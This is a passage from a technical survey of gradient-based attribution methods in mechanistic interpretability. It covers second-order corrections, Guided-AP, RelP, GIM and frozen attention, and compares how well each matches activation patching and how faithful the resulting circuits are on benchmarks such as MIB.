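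Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as unreliable if its relative error was above 50%. A randomly chosen unreliable estimate had a higher $\tilde R$ than a randomly chosen reliable one 70% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). With a threshold of 0.3, the score caught 89% of the unreliable estimates but flagged 40% of all estimates, and nearly two-thirds of those flagged were reliable.

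Zhang and Wang also divided components into quarters by the size of the activation difference or of the true effect, and report an AUC above 0.97 within every quarter except the lowest. Leaving out components with tiny effects is reasonable, since a large relative error matters little when the effect is close to zero. But a researcher can't sort components by true effect without patching them, which the score was meant to avoid. The 0.70 figure better indicates how the score performs on an unsorted list from that model.

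The recommended workflow is to calculate $\tilde R$ for every component and apply the correction only where $\tilde R$ is high. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that this gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the compute. However, $\tilde R$ contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and the correction is half of that term, so once $\tilde R$ has been calculated, applying a single-step correction to every component takes almost no extra compute. The paper's timing estimates count second derivatives only for the flagged components, so they omit the compute spent choosing them. Researchers could still save time by using the score to decide where to take more steps or patch directly.

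### One component at a time or all together

A second-order correction for one component requires differentiating $g \cdot \delta$ separately for that component. Even if all components share the first gradient, this takes longer than the forward pass needed to patch the component. Correcting components separately is therefore slower than measuring their effects exactly by patching.

Zhang and Wang describe a faster calculation that handles all components together. On Pythia-410M it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. It joins all the activation differences into one long vector, multiplies this by the Hessian for all components, and reads off each component's share. But the share for component $i$ is

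$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes the interactions with every other component $j$. The effect of patching $i$ alone depends only on $H_{ii}$.

For the earlier pair of redundant components, the gradient estimate of $-0.09$ for zeroing either one was already exact, but the joint calculation adds $-0.405$, giving $-0.495$. Integrated gradients along a shared path also gives each component $-0.495$, and Zhang and Wang criticise that method for mixing interactions into the scores.

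These interactions can be very large in a real model. Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's interaction terms with its own curvature on IOI in Qwen3-8B, in their later paper with Zheng. The median ratio of interactions to curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Giving each component's difference a random sign and repeating the calculation can cancel the interactions on average. But for a head with a ratio of 77, the noise would shrink to the size of the head's own curvature only after about 6,000 repetitions. Calculating the correction separately for all 1,152 heads would take fewer calculations.

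### Learning the error from exact measurements

The same paper introduced Guided-AP, the method described earlier for correcting estimates with a sample of ablations. For the neurons in one layer on a single prompt, the full procedure is:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
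3. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, and subtract each neuron's estimate from its measured effect.
4. Take the median of these 64 errors.
5. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest absolute estimates.
6. Use the measured effect for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the estimate for every other neuron.

Using the median instead of the mean matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, their mean is 0.116, but their median of 0.02 is a much better correction for a typical neuron. The median gave lower errors than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

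The sample also needs to be representative of the neurons it will correct. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the estimates were less accurate than with no correction in eight of the nine combinations. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the error almost doubled.

Guided-AP had a lower average error than ordinary screening given the same computing time. In Gemma-2-9B, the reduction ranged from 17% on IOI to 26% on factual completion. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18%, even though 256 measurements covered only 1% of the neurons in a layer.

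These percentages describe reductions in an error that was already small. The table gives results for IOI in Gemma-2-9B, with error expressed as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
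| Five second-order steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP with 256 measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer. In separate timings on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. Part of this gap arises because the implementation ran measurements in batches of 16 but Hessian-vector products one at a time. The table also covers only neurons, and the second-order correction had helped heads more. Still, two of the authors had proposed that correction, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. This overlap in authorship also means that the two papers are not independent tests of either method.

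Guided-AP's correction improves the sizes of the estimates but does little to help find important neurons. It adds the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, so it can't change the order of those estimates from most negative to most positive. Both Guided-AP and ordinary screening found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

Some of the shared error may also be numerical. The measured effects are all differences from the same clean value of the metric, so a rounding error in that value would shift all of them equally. When the researchers recalculated the measured effects with a more precise final step, the gain on IOI in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 10%, and the gain on factual completion in Qwen3-32B fell from 18% to 8%.

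Whether Guided-AP saves computing time depends on the task and the accuracy required. To bring the average error in Gemma-2-9B below 1% on IOI, Guided-AP needed 2.1 seconds per layer and ordinary screening needed 16.4. For subject–verb agreement, ordinary screening reached the target with 32 measurements and was faster. On factual completion, Guided-AP with 256 measurements did not reach the target.

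### Reusing the error across prompts

A second version of Guided-AP learns each head's mean error from earlier prompts. The researchers took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, testing the heads on each prompt in order from largest estimate to smallest. They then added each measured head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. Heads they had never measured kept their original averages. The correction required no ablations on the new prompts.

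As mentioned earlier, this correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using the 1,600 measured effects to correct the gradient was at least 5.8 times more accurate than averaging them.

On IOI, however, the correction increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly in Qwen3-8B, and it had no established benefit for subject–verb agreement. One likely reason is that the researchers measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is $+0.4$ on a quarter of prompts and $-0.1$ on the rest, averaging $+0.025$. If its estimate is large only on the first group, the learned correction will be $+0.4$, which increases the size of the average error from 0.025 to 0.375. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large.

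The researchers also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt, this lowered the error by 12% on IOI in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same projected compute over 10,000 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the compute needed to learn the errors always outweighed the benefit. Where correcting average effects helped at all, the benefit made up for the extra compute after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

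### Bounding the largest missed effect

The subsampling check by Kramár and colleagues puts an upper limit on the size of any effect among the components that nobody has patched. Second derivatives and learned errors do not rule out a large effect there. The check relies only on measured effects, so it works even where the gradient is badly wrong.

For each component $n$, let $\bar i_+$ be the average effect of the sets that contain it and $\bar i_-$ the average effect of the sets that don't. The test starts by assuming that the component's true effect is at least $\theta$, then asks whether the data contradict this. The test statistic is

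$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{s_n},$$

where $s_n$ is the standard error of the difference between the averages. A large $t_n$ means that an effect of size $\theta$ would be hard to reconcile with the data. To claim that no component has an effect this large, the researcher must rule it out for every one of them, so the $p$-value for the whole claim is the largest of the individual $p$-values.

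For example, suppose the difference between a component's averages is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. At 99% confidence, the component's effect is below about $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 = 0.043$. Using four times as many random sets would halve the standard error and, if the difference stayed at 0.02, lower the limit to 0.032.

The overall limit depends on the component with the highest individual limit, so a long list requires more samples. If 100,000 components all had no effect and each had a standard error of 0.01, chance alone would probably give one of them a difference of about 0.044. The overall limit would then be about 0.067. Setting aside the highest-scoring components first keeps their large effects from adding noise to every comparison.

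Interactions between components can bias the result, as with any estimate from subsampling. Including each component with a smaller probability reduces this bias but increases the standard error, because each component appears in fewer sets. The limit also applies only to patching one component at a time, so a backup head that does nothing until another head fails can pass the test with an effect close to zero.

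## Backward passes that replace the true gradient

Some methods change the gradient itself rather than adding a second-order correction to the estimate. They run the forward pass as usual but use a different derivative rule at some of the nonlinear operations in the backward pass, so the result is no longer the model's local Jacobian.

Modified backward passes usually treat part of an operation as a constant. For example, the earlier metric $L = a^2$ can be written as $a \times a$. At $a = 3$, the true gradient is 6, but a backward pass that treats the second factor as the constant 3 gives a gradient of 3.

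| New value of $a$ | True change | True gradient | Second factor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-9$ | $-18$ | $-9$ |
| 1 | $-8$ | $-12$ | $-6$ |
| 2.9 | $-0.59$ | $-0.60$ | $-0.30$ |

The altered rule is exact for zero ablation because 3 is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. It also estimates the effect of moving $a$ to 1 more accurately than the true gradient does. But for a small change in $a$, it gives only half the effect, while the true gradient is nearly exact.

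### Frozen attention and normalisation

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use this approach to map how features inside a language model affect one another. They replace the MLP blocks with a trained cross-layer transcoder, which computes the blocks' outputs from sparse features. For each prompt, they fix every attention weight and normalisation denominator at its value in the original model's run.

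Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear. A head with fixed attention weights only takes a weighted sum of values, and normalisation with a fixed denominator only rescales. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ reads the stream along the direction $e_t$, the contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J_{\text{frozen}}\, d_s,$$

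where $J_{\text{frozen}}$ combines the residual stream and the frozen heads between the two features. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 3 and reaches $t$ through one head, which gives its position a weight of 0.8. If each unit of $s$ that arrives adds 0.5 to the input of $t$ and the denominator is 2, the contribution is $3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 / 2 = 0.6$.

In the frozen model, removing $s$ lowers the input to $t$ by exactly 0.6 if the features between them keep their activations. The contributions from all sources, including constant terms and the transcoder's errors, add up to the total input to $t$. The effect of $s$ on features beyond $t$ is again an approximation, because $t$ has a nonlinear activation function.

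When attention is frozen, the scores can't be used to explain why a head attended where it did. Suppose a head has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two positions, and only the first position's value raises the metric, by 1 per unit of weight. A feature that affects the first position's key but not its value gets a score of zero through this head, even if removing the feature would lower the first position's weight to 0.1 and so reduce the head's contribution to the metric from 0.8 to 0.1.

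Freezing attention can hide a large part of a circuit. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found heads that change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. When attention is frozen, the gradient along that path is zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method's failure to explain attention patterns is one of its limitations.

### The rules of relevance patching

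Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers, uses a wider set of altered backward-pass rules. It treats the model's output, or a metric computed from it, as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined LRP with attribution patching. In LRP, the relevance of an activation $a_i$ is $R_i = a_i \rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is its propagation coefficient. Relevance patching, or RelP, puts this coefficient in place of the gradient:

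$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho.$$

It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

For a linear operation $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} a_i$, the basic rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, a_i}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

Since $R_j = z_j \rho_j$, the $z_j$ cancels and leaves $\rho_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,\rho_j$, which is the ordinary backward pass. RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only at nonlinear operations:

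| Operation | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Fix the denominator |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Fix the factor that multiplies the input |
| Product of two numbers in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Fix the attention weights (optional) |

Fixing the denominator prevents the problem described earlier, in which gradient times activation for the whole final residual stream is always zero.

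RelP's rule for activation functions depends on their form. For example, GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so it uses $\Phi(x)$ as the slope. At $x = -0.75$, the true slope is almost zero, but $\Phi(x)$ is 0.227. Setting $x$ to zero raises the output by 0.170, which RelP predicts exactly, while the true gradient predicts almost no change.

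RelP can also get the direction of a change wrong. GELU dips below zero for negative inputs, then rises back towards zero as the inputs become more negative. Moving $x$ from $-0.75$ to $-2$ therefore raises the output by 0.124, but RelP predicts a fall of 0.283. The true gradient predicts almost no change, which is closer but still wrong.

Many newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. Gradient times activation counts the product twice, once through each number. In the $a^2$ example, it gives $3 \times 6 = 18$, twice the value of the metric. Halving the gradient restores the correct total.

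The attention rule freezes the attention weights, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe this rule but do not use it in their experiments. Their backward pass uses the true softmax derivative, so it can still miss effects through saturated attention.

### How well RelP matches activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, using the logit difference as the metric. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The table shows the Pearson correlation with measured patching effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

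| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
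| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and mostly small for attention, where attribution patching already did well. Qwen2-7B was the largest model tested, and none of its correlations exceeded 0.63 even with RelP. One model isn't enough to tell whether size was the cause, but the near-perfect results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

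Much of the rise in Pearson correlation from 0.20 to 0.99 in GPT-2 small may come from correcting the estimate for the first MLP block, where Nanda had found that attribution patching worked poorly. One bad estimate can dominate a Pearson correlation. The researchers applied all their rules together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. They also didn't score individual heads or neurons, for which attribution patching is usually more accurate.

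They also used RelP and integrated gradients to find circuits of sparse features and of neurons for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful. RelP needs only one backward pass, which makes it attractive for this task. The comparison didn't measure agreement with patching, so it doesn't show which method better predicts the effect of an ablation.

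The two approaches can disagree a great deal. Li and Subramani scored the same examples with RelP and EAP-IG, the version of integrated gradients that blends the input embeddings. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani also compared the circuits the methods found for the same task, dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. This overlap was 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37% of their components.

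EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more than this, at 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed a circuit's components more than changing the task did. These figures don't show which method is closer to measured effects, but two such different rankings can't both be accurate.

### Attention keys that can replace each other

Suppose a head gives three keys weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their values raise the metric by 1, 1 and 0 per unit of weight. The head's contribution is 0.98. By the softmax formula given earlier, the gradient at the first key's score is

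$$s_1(h_1 - \bar h) = 0.49 \times (1 - 0.98) = 0.0098.$$

Removing the first key shifts nearly all of its weight to the second, which contributes just as much:

| Keys removed | Remaining contribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.961 | 0.019 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.980 |

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It resembles the redundancy between layers described earlier, but happens inside a single softmax. Removing one key alone also has little effect, so the small gradient is not mainly an error of the linear approximation.

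They prove a bound on the gradient. If all the keys with a weight above some small $\epsilon$ contribute equally, then the gradient at the score of any such key $j$ is at most

$$\epsilon\, s_j \sum_k |h_j - h_k|,$$

where the sum covers only the other, low-weight keys. In the example, $\epsilon = 0.02$ gives $0.02 \times 0.49 \times 1 = 0.0098$, which is exactly the gradient.

To look for this in real models, Edin and colleagues selected attention patterns that included at least one of the most important 1% of weights. They kept those in which at least two keys had a weight above 0.01 and all such keys contributed almost equally. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

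The researchers chose these cases because they met the condition in the proof. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism operates in real models, but it doesn't show how much of a typical prediction depends on the mechanism.

### What GIM changes

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass.

The first flattens the attention weights. GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax and uses the new weights in the softmax derivative. In the three-key example, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. The gradient at the first key's score rises from 0.0098 to 0.042 because the third key, whose contribution differs from the other two, now has more weight.

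Flattening the weights can help when an earlier component affects several keys at once. Suppose all three keys would have equal weight without the component, which raises the scores of the first two by 3.2. Removing it would lower the head's contribution by 0.31. The ordinary gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.06, and the flattened weights give 0.27.

But a flatter softmax can reduce a gradient that was correct. If one key has half the attention and 999 others share the rest equally, dividing the scores by 2 lowers the first key's weight to 0.03. If only that key contributes to the metric, the gradient at its score falls from 0.25 to 0.03. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by testing Gemma-2-2B on two datasets and found that the best value varied between models and datasets.

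The second change treats the normalisation denominators as constants, as RelP does. The third halves the gradient at products of two quantities that depend on the same input. GIM does this where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and inside gated MLPs.

Halving the gradient is only sometimes correct. Suppose a query of 12 multiplies a key of 15 to give 180. If removing a component sets both to zero, the true change is $-180$, but the ordinary gradient gives $-360$, so halving it gives the right answer. If removing the component sets only the query to zero, the ordinary gradient correctly gives $-180$ and halving it gives $-90$. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes dividing by 2 too coarse.

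If a component affects the metric only through one head's values, GIM halves an estimate that may already have been correct. The factors multiply along a path, so if the path runs through the values of two heads in succession, GIM reduces the estimate to a quarter. GIM leaves the direct path to the output at full size, so the halving changes components' ranking as well as their scores.

### GIM's results

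Edin and colleagues scored edges with GIM's modified backward pass and tested the resulting circuits on the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. One of the benchmark's measures is the area under the faithfulness curve as a circuit grows from no edges to the whole model. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out edges that push towards wrong answers.

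Another measure penalises differences from the full model in either direction. GIM and EAP-IG both averaged 0.07 on it. This measure ranks edges by absolute score, while the first one preserves signs, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main advantage is distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones.

They also removed each change in turn, but did this for input-token scores because these took less compute to calculate. One test removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much the output changed, so a higher result was better. Without halving, the result was worse in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.09 to 0.63. Without the temperature change, the result differed by at most 0.13 and improved in nine combinations. In a second test, which removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, the temperature change made a larger difference, mainly in one Qwen model.

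The change designed for attention self-repair therefore seems to contribute less than the halving does, at least when scoring tokens. Edin and colleagues expect these results to apply to circuits too, since the backward pass is the same, but they didn't test each change separately on circuits.

### Better circuits but worse estimates for single heads

Zhang and Wang compared GIM with attribution patching on individual heads and found that GIM had larger errors on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error for the five most important heads was 18.1% with attribution patching and 54.7% with GIM. The exception was the greater-than task in the same model, where the error was 44.1% with attribution patching and 41.4% with GIM.

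Besides the problem with the scale of its scores, GIM identified fewer of the true top five heads than attribution patching in eight of nine comparisons, and fewer of the true top ten in all nine. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the top five, while attribution patching found 46%.

Zhang and Wang attribute the disagreement to GIM being designed to find faithful circuits of edges rather than to score components accurately. But a component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so working with edges can't by itself explain the disagreement. A more important difference is that the circuit benchmark removes many edges at once, whereas Zhang and Wang patched one head at a time.

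In the three-key example, suppose one earlier component is responsible for the first key and another for the second. Removing either component causes a drop of 0.019, and removing both causes a drop of 0.98. Scoring each component at 0.49 would keep both in the circuit and preserve the behaviour, but each estimate would be about 25 times too large in Zhang and Wang's test. Scores of 0.019 would be exactly right in that test but might leave both components out of the circuit.

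Edin and colleagues found evidence that the two goals differ in practice. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ranking edges by the measured effect of patching each one gave circuit scores of 1.21 on IOI and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. Even a perfect estimate of single-edge effects would therefore have scored lower than GIM on this model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ranking by measured effects scored slightly higher than GIM (2.30 against 2.24).

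The finding on single heads is also uncertain. Zhang and Wang mention only a change to the softmax when describing their implementation of GIM. If they left out the fixed denominators and the halving, their results don't apply to the full method. In another of their comparisons, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That median covers all heads, most of which have small effects, so it is compatible with larger errors among the top five.

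### What justifies a rule that is not a derivative

LRP's original justification is conservation, meaning that the scores add up to the quantity they explain. Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because dividing the metric equally among all components would satisfy it without giving any information about them.

Conservation can also conflict with accurate ablation estimates. In the three-key example, the separate effects of removing the first two keys add up to 0.038, but the two keys together account for 0.98, so no set of scores can match both figures. RelP's scores don't conserve the total in any case, because it multiplies the propagation coefficient by an activation difference rather than the activation itself. In the $a^2$ example, the coefficient of 3 times the activation of 3 gives the full metric of 9, but RelP estimates that patching $a$ to 1 changes the metric by $-6$, when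 the actual change is $-8$.

The better argument for RelP is that its scores agree with measured patching effects, though that evidence covers only the models, tasks and components researchers have tested. RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note, and GIM requires setting a temperature. A different architecture or a much longer prompt could therefore need different choices.

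GIM's flattened softmax is meant to approximate the joint effect of changing several attention scores. In the cases of self-repair that Edin and colleagues selected, it matched the measured effect of ablating two scores together better than the true gradient did. They acknowledge that the joint effect is the right target only if the change affects all the interacting scores, and they call their assumption that it always does naive.

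Frozen attention needs a different justification, because its scores are exact for a model whose attention can't change. The scores can show what information the heads moved, given where they attended. To test whether they also predict the original model's behavior, a researcher has to change a feature in that model and let its attention change too.

Unlike the true gradient, these altered rules are not guaranteed to become more accurate as the change gets smaller. For example, if a rule halves the gradient of $a^2$, the estimate stays about 50% too small however little $a$ moves. Integrated gradients become more accurate with more steps, but RelP and GIM have no setting that brings their estimates closer to the measured effect.

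## From component scores to circuits and pruned models

A researcher turns scores into a circuit by keeping the highest-scoring edges or components and ablating the rest. Pruning uses the same kind of ranking to shrink a model by deleting its lowest-scoring parts. Both methods change many parts at once, but each score estimates the effect of changing one part of an otherwise intact model.

### From a ranking to a circuit

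Hanna and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Their procedure was:

1. Score every edge and choose how many to keep.
2. Select that number of edges, using absolute scores.
3. Discard any component with no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until none are left.
4. Run the model on a clean prompt, but make every unselected edge carry its activation from the corrupted prompt.
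5. Compare the metric with that of the full model.

In step 4, the input to component $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in this run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Even $z_u$ can differ from the normal clean activation, because some of the inputs to $u$ may be corrupted. If the circuit's metric is $m$, and the full model's is $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, the faithfulness is

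$$f = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

The simplest way to do step 2 is to take the edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search gave more faithful circuits. The search starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, so every selected edge has a route to the output. Ranking by signed scores would produce circuits that perform the task better, but would leave out components that make the right answer less likely.

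### Why good scores can give a bad circuit

Suppose a head has one outgoing edge to the logits with a score of 4, and ten incoming edges with scores of 0.4 each. A cut-off of 1 keeps the outgoing edge but removes all the incoming ones. The head then computes its output from corrupted inputs alone, so the remaining edge carries a corrupted activation and contributes nothing. This can happen even if all eleven scores are exactly right. A similar failure can occur if the selection leaves out both of two redundant components.

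Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement, in which "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb. With ordinary edge attribution patching, many heads in the selected circuits had no inputs, so step 3 discarded the entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges. The circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. The other scoring methods scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block highly, which a faithful circuit must include.

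EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients over blended inputs, did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks. Its circuits were more faithful by about 10 percentage points on greater-than when the circuits were small, and by at least 20 points at every size on the task of naming the country of a given capital. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 60% when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from measured edge-patching effects quickly passed 80%.

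Estimated effects sometimes gave a better circuit than measured ones. For prompts such as "diamonds, and other", which should continue with a category like "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on measured effects did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the better result may come from leaving out heads that lower the metric. A circuit without those heads could match the full model's score even if it also lacked some heads that raise the metric.

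### Comparison with a search that tests each edge

ACDC searches backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the metric by less than a threshold, ACDC removes that edge permanently before testing the next. If two edges can replace each other, ACDC removes one of them. Patching the other then has a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. A ranking from a single backward pass can't capture how removing one edge changes the importance of another.

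ACDC tests each edge once, using one forward pass per edge, so the number of passes grows roughly quadratically with the number of components. Syed and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. GPT-2 small requires more than 30,000 passes, compared with two forward passes and one backward pass for edge attribution patching.

Syed and colleagues compared the methods on IOI, greater-than and Python docstring completion by a small attention-only model. Their reference circuits were ones that earlier researchers had found by hand. At each cut-off, they measured the share of reference edges that a method recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Edge attribution patching had the largest area under the resulting curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

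This good result came despite inaccurate estimates. On the docstring task, the gradient scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured patching effects and were typically about twice as large. For the outlying edges that Syed and colleagues examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation approached its corrupted value, so the linear estimate was too large. They also used the scores to discard most edges and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the reference circuit better than the scores alone.

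### Overlap with another circuit

Recovering a hand-found circuit is an uncertain test, because the people who found it may have missed something. Hanna and colleagues also showed that two circuits can overlap substantially but behave differently. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. They measured the overlap between circuits with the same ratio used in the earlier comparison of RelP and EAP-IG.

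Overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but much of this came from the extremes. Circuits with little in common generally failed on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones succeeded. The capital-to-country and category circuits had an intermediate overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capital task, while the capital circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The circuits for two versions of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and worked well on each other's prompts.

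The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it on other tasks. It also matters which edges two circuits share, but overlap gives a marginal edge the same weight as the edge into the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its score.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness by reproducing the model's output, yet omit backup heads that are inactive on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues tested for such omissions by ablating the same additional components in both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. Hanna and colleagues thought this test required too much computation and were unsure which random ablations would be sensible.

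### Rankings on a common benchmark

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same prompts. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, and Mueller and colleagues report results for 11 combinations of model and task.

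Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two measures are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when a method finds the components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is low when the circuits behave like the full model, including its mistakes. These are CMD results for several kinds of score, with the average over all 11 combinations in the last column:

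| Score | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, colours | Llama, hard ARC questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Nodes, ordinary gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Edges, ordinary gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
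| Edges, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Edges, integrated gradients layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Edges, measured patching effect | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |

Edge scores did far better than node scores, partly because the benchmark measures circuit size in edges, and including a node adds all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so it can't fit into any of the four smallest circuits.

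Integrated gradients over inputs had the lowest average distance, but only because of one result, IOI in Qwen. Without it, ordinary gradients would have had a slightly lower average. Across the 11 combinations, integrated gradients did better than ordinary gradients on four, tied on four and did worse on three. Their lead was much clearer on CPR, as the earlier comparison with GIM showed.

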